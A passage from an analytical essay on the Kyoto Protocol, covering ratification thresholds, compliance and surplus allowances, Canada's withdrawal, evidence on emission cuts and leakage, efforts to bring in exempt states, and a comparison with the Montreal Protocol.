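If every Annex I state except the United States ratified, they would account for 63.9 per cent of Annex I emissions, 8.9 points above the 55 per cent threshold. Any state with a share larger than 8.9 per cent could then block the treaty by itself. Russia had 17.4 per cent, so without Russia and the United States the total could not exceed 46.5 per cent. If the United States had ratified, the other states could have reached 82.6 per cent without Russia, and Russia would have had no veto.

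Japan, with 8.5 per cent, fell just short of being able to block the treaty alone. If Australia also stayed out, the margin would shrink to 6.8 points and it could. Neither country had ratified when governments met in Bonn in July 2001, four months after Bush's letter, to settle the detailed rules. Europe therefore needed both Russia and Japan, as well as most of the smaller states.

Most of the concessions concerned forests. Governments had agreed to let states count some of the carbon absorbed by managed forests towards their limits, up to a ceiling for each state. At Bonn, Japan won a ceiling of 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, equal to about 4 per cent of its base-year emissions, while its whole target was a cut of 6 per cent. Canada's ceiling was 12 million tonnes. Russia received 17.6 million and complained that this was too low, and the other parties raised it to 33 million at Marrakesh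 that November. That is equivalent to 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 600 million over the first commitment period.

Russia already had surplus allowances and did not need forest credits to meet its limit, but every credit it could use at home freed another unit for sale. The United States had been the largest likely buyer of those units, so its exit left Russia with less to gain from the treaty just when the other parties most needed Russia to take part.

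The European Union refused a compromise with the United States over forest credits at The Hague in November 2000, in the last weeks of the Clinton administration. Within a year it made similar concessions to Japan, Canada and Russia. That makes it hard to believe that European governments cared more about a strict treaty than about having enough members, at least once they risked having no treaty.

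Russia still waited three more years to ratify. By early 2004 the states that had ratified accounted for 44.2 per cent of industrialised states' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and only Russia or the United States could bring the total to the 55 per cent needed for the Protocol to enter into force. Russia was also trying to join the World Trade Organization, for which it needed the European Union's agreement. The two sides settled terms on 21 May 2004, and Vladimir Putin said that day that Europe's flexibility would help speed up ratification of Kyoto. Russia filed its ratification that November, which raised the total to 61.6 per cent, and the Protocol entered into force ninety days later.

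## Whether limits on some states cut emissions or moved them

Every state that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol until the end of its first commitment period met its limit. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) reports that world greenhouse gas emissions still grew by 37 per cent between 1990 and 2010. Neither fact settles whether the limits worked, though supporters of the treaty tend to cite the compliance and critics the growth. A state can meet its limit without the treaty having caused it to cut emissions. A cut that the treaty did cause may achieve little if the emissions move to an exempt state, or if emissions in exempt states grow by many times the amount cut.

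### Who met the limits

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) compared the final emissions data for 2008 to 2012 with the units each government held. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, 27 emitted no more than their limits allowed. The other nine were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of what the group was allowed to emit in a year, and they covered it by acquiring units from abroad.

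The 36 countries had promised to cut their combined emissions to 4 per cent below the base year. By Morel and Shishlov's count, emissions fell by 24 per cent, so the target was probably easy to meet.

States met their limits easily partly because of the accounting rules. Without the rules on forests, Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia would have exceeded their limits. Australia could count forest clearance in its base year, which increased its allowance by 31.6 per cent of its base-year emissions. Iceland excluded four industrial plants, which produced 14 per cent of its emissions, under an exemption for very small emitters that governments agreed at Marrakesh. No state had to count emissions from international flights and shipping, which rose by 52 per cent among the bound states between 1990 and 2012.

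Credits from projects in exempt states, which covered about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, were another weak point. Martin Cames and colleagues at the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, judged in *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016) that 85 per cent of the projects they covered were unlikely to have delivered the full extra cuts they claimed. A state that complied by buying such credits may have raised global emissions slightly. But few states needed them to comply, because the surplus of allowances was much larger.

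### The surplus allowances

On average, the bound states emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their joint limit. Shishlov and colleagues put the surplus allowances of the former Soviet bloc at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, which is nearly all of the margin.

Morel and Shishlov measured the surplus as the fall in the bloc's emissions between the base year and 1997. This fall came before any Kyoto limit existed, and the bloc's economies began to recover around 1997. Over the same years, the other bound states that stayed in the treaty together cut their yearly emissions by only 0.08 billion tonnes.

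Simple subtraction from Shishlov and colleagues' figures gives the group's position in some cases that did not happen.

| Case | Emissions compared with the joint limit, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| What happened | 2.4 below |
| No surplus allowances | 0.2 below |
| No surplus allowances and no forest rules | 0.2 above |
| United States and Canada taking part | 1.4 below |
| United States and Canada taking part, no surplus allowances | 0.8 above |

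American membership alone would not have made the limits demanding. The United States would have been well over its own limit, but Russia and Ukraine had more than enough units to sell it. Russia had spare units because negotiators had based its limit on emissions from before its economy collapsed. The group would have had to cut much more than it did only if the former Soviet bloc had faced tighter limits and both the United States and Canada had been members.

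Over five years the surplus came to about 11 billion units. Morel and Shishlov estimated that governments could carry up to 7 billion unused units into the second commitment period, enough to make its limits nearly meaningless. Before the Copenhagen conference, *Too hot to handle*, a report by the Dutch environment agency PBL, had suggested that buyers could avoid this by refusing to use the surplus. Russia insisted that limiting the carry-over would be inconsistent with the Protocol (Endalew 2010, *GHG Emissions and the Kyoto Protocol*). At Doha in 2012, the European Union, Japan, Australia and several others declared that they would not buy surplus units from the first period. Russia took no limit for the second period, so it could not use its surplus then either.

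The second period was a weaker test of the treaty because the amendment that created it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

### How Canada left

Canada is the only state that ratified a Kyoto limit and then withdrew. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified in December 2002, knowing that the United States was out and that China had no limit. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but the government never passed a law requiring industry to make the cuts. Alberta, the main oil province, opposed ratification and was expanding production from its oil sands. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about a quarter above the 1990 level.

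Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006 and said Canada's Kyoto target was out of reach. Because they lacked a majority, the opposition parties were able to pass a law in 2007 requiring the government to publish a plan for meeting the target. The government published a plan in which it explained why it would not meet the target. Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, went to court, but a federal judge ruled in 2008 that it was up to Parliament to hold ministers to the law.

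Harper won a majority in May 2011. On 12 December, the day after the Durban conference ended, his environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the Protocol. He said that meeting the limit would mean taking every vehicle off Canadian roads or sending about C$14 billion to other countries for no environmental benefit. He added that the Protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States and China. Parliament repealed the 2007 law in 2012. Daniel Turp, a law professor in Montreal, lost a court case in which he argued that the government could not withdraw while the law was in force.

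The C$14 billion figure is doubtful. Canada was emitting about 700 million tonnes a year and had an allowance of about 560 million, so it needed roughly 700 million units over the five years. At C$14 billion, each would have cost C$20. Credits from exempt states were selling for well under half of that when Kent spoke, and for less than one euro a year later. States had until 2015 to buy units, so Canada could probably have complied for less than C$1 billion. Kent could not have known how far prices would fall, and he had a point that buying surplus units would have done nothing for the climate. Still, he presented withdrawal as the only way to avoid ruinous costs, when Canada could have complied cheaply by buying those units.

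Canada's exit is therefore poor evidence that exemptions drive states out. China's exemption and the American absence had not changed since 2002, but Canada's government had, and the country would soon have had to pay for exceeding its limit. The exit is better evidence of how weakly the limits bound states, since a state well over its limit could leave without penalty, and Canada, which most needed to pay, did leave.

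### Whether the limits caused the cuts

The raw totals are weak evidence of what the treaty achieved. According to Endalew, emissions from all Annex I states, including the United States, fell by 3.9 per cent between 1990 and 2007, but rose by 3.1 per cent between 2000 and 2007, when governments were supposed to be preparing for the limits. Morel and Shishlov calculate that developed countries' yearly emissions then dropped by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009, as the financial crisis hit. That drop made many governments' emissions records look better.

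To isolate the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what the bound states would have emitted without it. They disagree about the effect because they make this estimate in different ways.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. States that ratify may differ from states that don't. For example, a country whose emissions are about to fall anyway has less to fear from a limit. To account for such differences, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification. As they explain in *What a Difference Kyoto Made* (2011), both treaties raised worries about sovereignty, so governments that accepted one tended to accept the other, but joining a war crimes court should not itself affect emissions. They then measured how emissions changed in the states whose ratification could be predicted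 from court membership.

A 2011 draft paper estimates that a binding Kyoto commitment lowered a state's own emissions by about 7 per cent but did not lower its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from producing everything people in the country consume or invest in, wherever those emissions occur. If both results are right, bound states replaced some of their own emissions with emissions from producing their imports.

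*Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2015) argues that such estimates, of 7 to 10 per cent, come from a faulty comparison. Emissions in industrialised states had been roughly flat since 1980, while those in exempt states had been rising. Suppose that bound states emit 100 both before and after the treaty, while exempt states go from 100 to 130 because they are industrialising. A researcher who assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend credits the treaty with a cut of 30, although it changed nothing. Using court membership may not solve this, because China and India, whose emissions were growing fastest, are not members either.

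Almer and Winkler estimate what a country would have emitted without a limit by using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of places that had none. For Canada, they chose weights so that the mix matched Canadian emissions and economic conditions as closely as possible before ratification, then compared Canada's later emissions with the mix's. They did this for 15 large Western emitters up to 2010, once with a mix of richer exempt countries and once with a mix of US states. To see how large a gap between actual emissions and the mix's could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise on 19 places that never had a limit. They counted a gap as significant only if it was larger, relative to the earlier mismatch, than the gaps in all 19.

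Canada's emissions ended up between 3 per cent below and 3 per cent above the mix of exempt states, and between 5 per cent below and 13 per cent above the mix of American states. None of these gaps was significant. Across all 15 countries, the only significant cut was in Belgium in 2005, and only against the mix of American states. In their published 2017 version, Almer and Winkler report "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

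Their method has a weakness too, since it would probably miss a small effect. Germany's emissions in 2008 were 17 per cent away from those of the mix of American states used for comparison, and even that gap did not pass the test, so a real cut of 7 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the other results are also hard to believe. By 2010 Norway's emissions were 77 per cent above those of its mix, and it is implausible that a limit made Norway emit more. More likely, the American states had stopped being a good match, because their emissions fell in the recession and as cheap gas replaced coal.

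Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019) uses a generalised form of the same method. It uses the states without limits to estimate a few shared influences on emissions, such as a world recession, rather than to find a mix for each country. It then estimates how strongly each bound state responded to those influences before the treaty and projects that response forward. Because it can treat all the bound states together, it can detect an average effect too small to see in any one of them. Maamoun estimates that emissions were about 7 per cent below the level expected without Kyoto, according to *Yes, it was a success*, Climate Foresight's interview with her. She adds that the targets were not ambitious enough. Her estimate assumes that each state's response to the shared influences stayed the same after the treaty, which may not be true of the fast-changing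 economies of eastern Europe.

In a companion interview, *No, it wasn't successful*, Winkler says there will never be a definitive answer, but any reductions were minimal. He and Maamoun disagree less than the two headlines suggest, since both allow for a cut of a few per cent.

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is easier to study because it covered some firms and industries but not others. In *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* (2020), Bayer and Aklin used emissions data by sector to estimate that the market cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 per cent, between 2008 and 2016, almost half of what the Union's governments had promised to cut under Kyoto. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside the market with similar ones outside it.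 They found that the firms inside cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent, and found no sign that those firms had shrunk.

The European Union created this market largely to meet its Kyoto limit, so the treaty deserves some of the credit. How much depends on whether European governments, which were keener on climate policy than most, would have created one anyway. *Dōmo arigatō Kyoto* (Morel, Shishlov and Bellassen, 2014) calls the Protocol's direct effect on domestic cuts unclear and regards domestic policies, above all the carbon market, as the main cause of those cuts. The evidence is consistent with a small cut in emissions, concentrated in countries that turned the limit into a law binding their own companies. The limit had no detectable effect on emissions in Canada, which passed no such law.

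### Whether the emissions moved abroad

Economists measure leakage as a rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the bound group ÷ cut inside it

Both parts of the fraction must include only changes that the limit caused. If a limit makes bound states cut 100 tonnes and makes emissions elsewhere rise by 20, the rate is 20 per cent and world emissions fall by 80 tonnes. At a rate of 100 per cent world emissions stay the same, and above that they rise.

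Emissions can leak in two ways. Steel buyers may switch from a bound producer to an exempt one, as the senators of 1997 feared. Or bound states may burn less oil and coal, which lowers world prices and leads other countries to burn more. Before data existed, economists used models of the world economy to try to predict the leakage rate, the share of bound states' cuts offset by higher emissions elsewhere. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) lists forecasts that mostly lie between 5 and 40 per cent, though one reaches 130 per cent.

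For that paper, they looked for leakage in trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They measured the carbon dioxide emitted in making the traded goods, rather than the goods' monetary value, and included emissions from the exporter's power stations and other suppliers. They then tested whether trade between two countries changed when one ratified a limit and the other did not. Their calculation allows for anything that affects all of a country's trade in a given year, such as an export boom or a new government.

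"Kyoto and Carbon Leakage" (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that having a Kyoto limit raised the carbon emitted in producing a state's imports from exempt states by about 8 per cent. Imports of basic metals and paper were among those that rose most. The paper concludes that Kyoto did cause leakage, the shift of emissions from bound states to exempt ones.

Aichele and Felbermayr's other estimates make this less certain. The 8 per cent figure fell to 2 per cent when they compared changes from one year to the next, and to 3 per cent when they left out China and the former communist countries. When they separated the effect on importers from the effect on exporters, they found that bound states did not import noticeably more carbon, but that their exports were about 10 per cent lower and about 8 per cent less carbon-intensive. This version controls less well for other differences between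 countries, but it suggests that part of the result reflects cleaner production in bound states, which is not leakage.

The 8 per cent is also not a leakage rate, which would divide the extra emissions carried by imports from exempt states by the emissions the treaty cut in the importing countries. Suppose the treaty raised the emissions carried by those imports from 1,000 million tonnes to 1,080 million. If it cut the importers' own emissions by 800 million tonnes, leakage through trade was 10 per cent. If it cut them by only 100 million, leakage was 80 per cent. Aichele and Felbermayr say this is why they cannot give a rate, and the dispute over how much the treaty cut emissions at home makes it unlikely that anyone can.

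Researchers who study the European carbon market mostly find no leakage. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019), Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan compared manufacturers' carbon costs with trade flows. Industries that faced higher costs did not lose more trade, measured in either money or carbon. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (2022), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues examined the emissions that multinationals reported by region between 2007 and 2014. They found no evidence that these companies shifted work between regions, although a firm with plants in both Europe and Asia would be the first to do so if leakage were common.

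These results are compatible with Aichele and Felbermayr's because the two kinds of study measure different things. Aichele and Felbermayr record only whether a state had ratified. Most of the bound states in their data ratified between 2001 and 2003, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, so the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the effect of China's entry into world markets. Naegele and Zaklan measure the cost of carbon, which was very low for most manufacturers, too low to justify moving production to another continent. The price of a European allowance fell from nearly €30 in 2008 to below €5 in 2013, and governments gave the most exposed industries many of their allowances free.

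The European studies therefore show that a weak limit with free allowances causes little leakage, but not what a strict limit would do. They are still evidence against the senators' worst predictions, because the limits governments were willing to impose were far too weak to drive a country's factories abroad.

Some of the movement of emissions that people blame on climate policy would have happened without it. By Morel and Shishlov's figures, consumption in the bound states outside the former Soviet bloc caused 5.9 per cent more carbon dioxide in 2011 than in 1990, as people bought more imported goods. But the United States and Canada shifted towards imports too. Industrial output in the bound states outside the former bloc grew by 2.9 per cent between 1990 and 2010 while industry's direct emissions fell by 20.6 per cent, so heavy industry did not simply leave western Europe and Japan. The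 United States, with no Kyoto limit, lost about four fifths of its primary aluminium production between 1997 and 2024. Power prices and foreign competition closed most of the plants that a limit would have closed in the Argonne study's worst case, but they took longer.

### Growth in the exempt states

National estimates from the Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, show how carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement changed after 1990. The figures are in billions of tonnes. The "bound states" are those that remained bound by their limits throughout the first period, which excludes Canada.

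| | 1990 | 1997 | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound states | 9.2 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| United States | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| China | 2.5 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| India | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| World | 22.8 | 24.3 | 35.0 | 37.8 |

Most of the fall in the bound states' emissions between 1990 and 2012 came before the Protocol was adopted in 1997. Between 1997 and 2012, their yearly emissions fell by about 0.3 billion tonnes, while China's rose by 6.3 billion and India's by 1.1 billion. Even if every bound state had stopped emitting in 2012, the world total would have been higher than in 1997.

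The senators of 1997 underestimated this growth. China passed the United States in 2006, nine years earlier than the forecast they had cited. The Byrd-Hagel resolution contains a different forecast, which Wold and colleagues reprint, that the emissions of developing countries as a group would pass those of the United States and the other OECD countries "as early as 2015". They did so about a decade before that date.

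The senators were right that a treaty without China would miss most of the growth in emissions, but the treaty probably caused little of China's growth. The estimates above give a rough upper bound. If the treaty cut the bound states' greenhouse gas emissions by 7 per cent, that was about 0.7 billion tonnes a year. Leakage of 40 per cent, near the top of the usual forecasts, would then have raised emissions outside the group by about 0.28 billion tonnes. Even if all of that increase was in China, it would explain less than 5 per cent of the growth in China's emissions between 1997 and 2012. With the outlying forecast of 130 per cent, it would explain about a seventh. If the treaty cut emissions at home by less than 7 per cent, as Almer and Winkler believe, it could have pushed even less abroad.

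The timing of China's emissions growth fits other causes better than the Protocol's limits. Its emissions grew fastest between 2002 and 2007, before the first commitment period began. In those years China was rapidly building cities, roads and power stations, and its exports boomed after it joined the World Trade Organization. Its largest single customer was the United States, which had no binding limit to push production abroad. The treaty explains even less of India's emissions growth, since much of it came from burning coal for electricity used at home.

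The treaty therefore left nearly all of the growth in China and India unlimited. It is harder to say how much a limit would have prevented. Forecasts in 1997 had China's emissions reaching the American level, perhaps 6 to 7 billion tonnes, in 2015. If China had accepted a ceiling that year based on those forecasts, it would have passed the ceiling by about 2007 and exceeded it by some 3 billion tonnes a year by 2012, more than the whole surplus of the former Soviet bloc could have covered. China would have had to slow its growth, clean up its power stations much earlier, or leave the treaty as Canada did. A more cautious Chinese government would have demanded a ceiling well above the forecasts, and if growth had then been slower than expected, China would have had surplus allowances of its own to sell. Forecasters overestimated Russia's emissions and underestimated China's, and a limit fixed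 ten years ahead could not adjust to either error.

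## Whether exempt states can be brought in later

Many supporters of the Kyoto Protocol regarded the exemptions as temporary and expected developing states to accept limits as they grew richer, until the treaty covered everyone. Only two exempt states, Malta and Cyprus, ever took on a Kyoto limit, both after joining the European Union. Others tried to take one on and failed, and the share of world emissions under a limit fell.

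### How a state could get a limit

A state without a limit could acquire one only if the parties amended Annex B. Governments had to receive the text six months before the conference that would vote on it. The conference had to seek consensus and, if that failed, could adopt the amendment by a three-quarters majority. Three quarters of all the parties, more than 140 of about 190, then had to complete their own procedures and send in a formal acceptance. The amendment took effect ninety days later for those that had accepted it.

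The negotiators had an easier method available, under which changes to most annexes take effect automatically after six months, except for governments that object in writing. The chairman's final draft, UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), excludes Annex B from this method. Because a state had to consent in writing, other governments could not force a limit on it, but the acceptance rule made it hard for an exempt state to volunteer for one.

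### What the negotiators rejected at Kyoto

Early in 1997 the United States proposed that the parties adopt limits for every state by 2005, with a mechanism to tighten them automatically according to agreed criteria. Raúl Estrada Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, judged the proposal to be outside the Berlin Mandate and left it to the full conference.

On 5 December, New Zealand proposed a date for bringing in the exempt states. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), all of them except the least developed would take on binding limits after 2014, and governments would agree the numbers by 2002. The exempt states would not be held to those limits if the industrialised states failed to meet theirs. The United States, Japan, Canada and Australia supported the idea. The European Union replied that the Berlin Mandate ruled out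 new commitments for developing states, but said it was willing to start a review that might lead to them. Brazil's delegate said "until you deliver, we don't discuss", and the spokesman for the G-77 and China ended his speech with the word "no". The conference did not discuss the proposal again.

That left an article on voluntary commitments, which Estrada had written himself. An exempt state would choose a base year and a limit, and submit them with an inventory and a forecast of its emissions. If the next conference accepted the offer, the limit would go into Annex B and take effect ninety days later, without any other government having to ratify it.

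Delegates debated the article in the early hours of 11 December. China argued that the commitments were voluntary only in name and would endanger the exempt status of any state that made one. India objected to creating a new category of parties, and Uganda predicted that voluntary commitments would not stay voluntary. The objectors had some reason to worry, because in October the European Union had named Mexico and South Korea as suitable candidates, which annoyed both. Samoa, speaking for 36 small island and low-lying states, wanted to keep the article, as did South Korea, Argentina and the United States. Fourteen speakers were broadly against it and thirteen broadly in favour. Estrada ruled that there was no consensus and deleted the article.

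Sari reports that time was running out and that negotiators had to drop either this article or the Clean Development Mechanism. The outcome suited China and India, since exempt states could earn money from the carbon market without accepting a limit. Sari also blames oil companies, which made developing states' participation a condition of American ratification while urging those states' governments to resist climate policy. The lobbying may have hardened some positions, but China and India had insisted on the exemption since 1995.

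### Argentina, Kazakhstan and Belarus

Argentina tried anyway. At a conference in Bonn in 1999 it announced a target of 2 to 10 per cent below its expected emissions for 2008 to 2012, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin (1999) reported. The limit would depend on the size of the economy:

allowed emissions = constant × √GDP

Argentina tied its allowed emissions to the square root of its GDP because farms produced a large share of its emissions, and farm emissions did not rise in step with GDP. If the economy grew by 21 per cent, allowed emissions would rise by 10 per cent, because √1.21 = 1.1.

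Argentina wanted to take part in all of Kyoto's trading schemes while remaining outside Annex I. No procedure allowed this, so it asked the parties to create one, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Argentina to assume voluntary commitment*. Pedace, a domestic critic, saw the offer of a voluntary commitment as a bid for a better chance of selling emission quotas, in *Argentinean Voluntary Commitment to Increase Emissions*. Access to trading was one motive, and the government's closeness to the United States was another. But the government was about to leave office, and its successor dropped the idea.

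Kazakhstan asked to join Annex I, the first step towards a Kyoto limit. In 2001 the parties agreed to treat it as an Annex I state under the Protocol once it ratified, which it did only in 2009. It then asked for an entry in Annex B, and the request was on the agenda of every yearly conference from 2009 (UNFCCC's *Proposal from Kazakhstan to amend Annex B to the Kyoto Protocol*) to 2012 (UNFCCC's document of the same title). Kazakhstan was offered a limit at Doha in 2012, when the first commitment period was almost over.

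Belarus should have been the easiest case. It was already in Annex I, and was missing from Annex B because it had not yet joined the 1992 convention when governments met at Kyoto. In November 2006 the parties agreed to limit it to 92 per cent of its 1990 emissions. But the United Nations' depositary record, *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol*, still lists the amendment as not in force, with 30 acceptances. Only 28 governments had accepted it by the end of 2012, when the limit would have expired. They included China, India and Russia, but not most members of the European Union.

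Governments had reason to hesitate over Belarus, whose emissions had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1990. A limit of 92 per cent of its 1990 level would have given it surplus allowances every year equal to almost a third of its 1990 emissions. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, attributes the difficulty of changing lists to burdensome procedures, contentious politics and similar worries about the environmental effect. She still argues for relaxing the procedures, to bring in new participants and narrow the divide between the two groups. Her case is strongest for a country like Argentina, whose emissions were growing. For Belarus, a faster procedure would mainly have put more unused allowances on the market.

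In 2012 the parties dealt with the surplus by agreeing at Doha to cancel any part of a state's new allowance that exceeded its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. This rule left Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had hoped to sell allowances or use them as room to grow, with little to gain from a limit. Neither ratified the amendment that contained the limit.

### Rich states that stayed exempt

South Korea and Singapore never asked to change groups. South Korea's emissions more than doubled between 1990 and 2012, and its emissions per person are now close to Russia's. Singapore has a higher income per person than the United States.

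No rule required exempt states to reconsider their position. The convention's only scheduled review of the lists added only European states, most of which had emerged from the break-up of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. When the European Union suggested that states joining the OECD should take on a limit, Mexico and South Korea answered that membership of other organisations had nothing to do with climate duties. A government in their position would have gained little by volunteering. It could already sell credits to bound states, and a limit would have imposed costs on its factories that Chinese competitors did not face.

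Malta and Cyprus moved out of the exempt group because, as members of the European Union, they already had to follow its climate laws. A Kyoto limit therefore added little to their obligations, and they had joined the Union for reasons other than climate policy.

### How the second commitment period shrank

Each bound state also had to agree to its next limit, and in 2010 several began to refuse. Japan declared in Cancún that it would not accept a second Kyoto limit under any conditions. It wanted one treaty for all the large emitters, and complained that Kyoto covered little more than a quarter of world emissions because the United States and China had no limits. Russia refused for similar reasons, and Canada withdrew from the protocol. New Zealand, which in 1997 had asked developing states to take on binding limits after 2014, chose in 2012 to make a non-binding pledge instead of accepting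 a second Kyoto limit.

The states that accepted limits for 2013 to 2020 produced about 14 per cent of world emissions, compared with about a quarter in the first period. Even for them the new limits were not very demanding. The European Union promised a cut of 20 per cent from 1990 levels, which its own law already required, and by 2012 its emissions had fallen by about 19 per cent.

Like Belarus's amendment, the Doha Amendment was then held up by the number of acceptances it needed. It did not receive the last of the required 144 until October 2020, so it took effect only on the final day of the commitment period. Until then, states carried out their limits voluntarily or under domestic law. Exempt states had even less reason to join than before, since the leaders were leaving and the legal status of the limits was in doubt.

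### The Montreal Protocol's delay for developing states

Governments had designed another environmental treaty differently ten years before Kyoto. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Its limits apply to every party, but a developing state could delay them by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main chemicals each year. Later amendments tightened the schedules. For chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, they became:

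| Step | Industrialised states | Developing states |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989, at the 1986 level | 1999, at the 1995–97 average |
| Cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| Phase-out, apart from a few exempted uses | 1996 | 2010 |

The Montreal Protocol's threshold only determined which states could delay their limits. Parties could qualify until the start of 1999, and no state had to leave the developing group if it later became rich. South Korea and Singapore are still in it. Staying in the group matters less than it did under Kyoto because the developing group has limits too, and its members did not have to negotiate again in 2010 over whether to give up CFCs.

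China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and wanted help paying for the switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by industrialised states, to cover the extra cost. It started with $160 million for three years, and would receive $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in funding. Rich and poor states have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, and a disputed decision needs a majority of each group.

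The treaty also makes it costly to stay outside. Members may not trade the chemicals with non-members, unless the non-member can show that it obeys the limits anyway. The ban extends to products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. South Korea, which exported such products, joined in 1992, by most accounts because of these bans.

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99 per cent from its peak. China closed nearly all its CFC production in 2007, more than two years early. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and stopped production in 2000, after foreign donors paid to close its plants.

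The worst known breach came later. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that air measurements showed emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China cracked down on illegal producers.

### Whether the rules or the chemicals made the difference

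CFCs were a much easier problem than carbon dioxide. A small number of chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American law professor Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought $1.4 trillion in benefits. The United States therefore had a reason to limit CFCs whether or not China did, but by most estimates of the time it had no such reason to limit carbon dioxide alone.

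Methyl bromide, another chemical under the same treaty, gives a rough test of how much the substitutes mattered. Farmers used it to kill soil pests, and had no equally cheap replacement for some crops. Industrialised states were supposed to stop using it by 2005. The United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of what it had used in 1991, and went on asking for smaller ones for over a decade. The treaty's dates and trade rules were much the same as for CFCs, but a leading state delayed its phase-out when compliance became expensive.

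The rules still seem to have mattered for states that joined later. China and India joined soon after the parties agreed to pay, and the bans gave exporters a reason to join even if they cared little about ozone. Because the dates were fixed, no government had to volunteer for a limit after its competitors had grown used to an exemption. The later Kigali Amendment used the same staggered dates and the Senate approved it, though it too cost the United States little.

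For carbon dioxide, the fund and the trade bans would have been much harder to copy than the dates. The fund could pay to convert a few hundred factories, but replacing China's coal power stations would have cost far more. The trade bans covered specific chemicals and the goods containing them. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and concluded in 1993 that this was impractical. Making nearly any export involves burning some fuel, so a carbon ban would have had to target goods for how they were made rather than what they contained.

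### New Zealand's rule applied to China

Suppose the Kyoto conference had accepted New Zealand's proposal. Governments would have settled China's limit by 2002, to take effect in 2015. They would have been negotiating at an unlucky moment. China's emissions had dipped in the late 1990s even though its economy was booming, and Sari gives average growth in emissions of only 3.4 per cent a year for the decade. China emitted about 3.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2002. If the negotiators had extended the trend of the 1990s for thirteen years, the limit would have been:

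3.9 × 1.034¹³ ≈ 6.0 billion tonnes a year

China emitted nearly 10 billion tonnes in 2015. To avoid a shortfall, the negotiators would have had to assume that its emissions would grow by more than 7 per cent a year, about twice the rate of the 1990s.

Argentina's formula would have corrected part of the error. By 2015, China's economy was about 3.4 times its 2002 size, and the square root of 3.4 is 1.84, which gives a limit of 7.2 billion tonnes. China would still have exceeded that limit, but by less than 3 billion tonnes instead of almost 4 billion.

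These gaps assume that China would have built the same power stations and steelworks even if it had known a limit was coming. Thirteen years' notice would have given it a reason to build some of them differently, and it could not have raised a limit fixed in 2002 by emitting more in the meantime. A dated rule is attractive mainly for these reasons, provided the state stays in the treaty.

China might have escaped its limit even without leaving the Protocol, because New Zealand's proposal made that limit conditional on the industrialised states' compliance. The proposal did not settle whether each state had to comply or only the group as a whole. If each had to, the American refusal to join and Canada's withdrawal would have released China. If only the total counted, the former Soviet bloc's surplus allowances would have satisfied the condition, even with the United States and Canada included.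 China could then have objected that it owed a real limit in return for a surplus created by the collapse of the Soviet economy. The proposal also would not have satisfied the Byrd-Hagel resolution, because China's limit would have begun in a later compliance period than America's.

A threshold would have brought some exempt states in sooner. In 2006 Niklas Höhne and colleagues proposed that a developing state should take on a limit once its emissions per person reached a set percentage of the world average. If governments had adopted this rule at Kyoto with a threshold of 100 per cent, it would have applied to South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states from the start and to China from about 2006, before the first commitment period began. India would still be exempt because its emissions per person are less than half the world average.

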